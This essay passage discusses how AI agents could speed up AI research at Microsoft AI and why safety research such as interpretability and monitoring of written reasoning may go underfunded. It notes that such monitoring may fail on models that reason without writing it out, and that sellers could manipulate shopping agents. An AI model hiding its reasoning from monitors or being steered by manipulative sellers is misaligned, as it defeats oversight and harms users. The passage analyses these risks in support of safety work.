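Microsoft AI's hill-climbing system suits AI agents well because it gives every change a clear score. If agents found and checked one 10% gain a week, the sixfold improvement that now takes the industry a year would take four or five months. That is optimistic, since gains often overlap and the larger tests need scarce chips, but the work requires no unusual ideas. More compute also lets a company run more agents and more experiments at once. Microsoft AI's kind of scaling could therefore speed up the loop that worries Suleyman, even if its leaders never try another method from Langford's group.

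Exploratory research could speed it up too, especially if someone found a design as important as the transformer. But people still choose most of the directions in exploratory research, so somebody has more chances to notice a problem and object. Agents may take over that work as well.

### Is safety research at risk too?

Suleyman's rule that Microsoft should build only what it can align depends on someone being able to tell whether it can align a given system. Some of the work needed to judge this has secure funding because products depend on it. Companies have to test a model for dangerous uses before they release it, and European law now requires such tests for the largest models, so even a manager under pressure to launch will pay for them.

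Like Langford's work, other safety research has an uncertain payoff, and no launch depends on it. That was true of Anthropic's early interpretability work and of the work of the OpenAI team that struggled to get compute despite the company's public pledge. Safety researchers also need access to large models, so they compete with everyone else for the same chips. A monitoring method that works on a small model may fail on one that can do more reasoning without writing it out.

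Microsoft's AI Frontiers did some of this work. Its simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, let researchers test whether dishonest sellers could manipulate AI agents that shop for people. The project is part of the agent research that Microsoft said would continue, and a company that sells agents has an obvious interest in it. Research on reading a model's internal numbers is further from any product, so it would probably be easier to cut.

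Nobody knows how to build a successor to monitoring written reasoning, and a company can currently release its next model without one. If frontier companies agreed, as Pachocki proposes, not to cross a limit until they had a successor, the research would become part of the next model's schedule, and the managers who control the chips would have a reason to share them.
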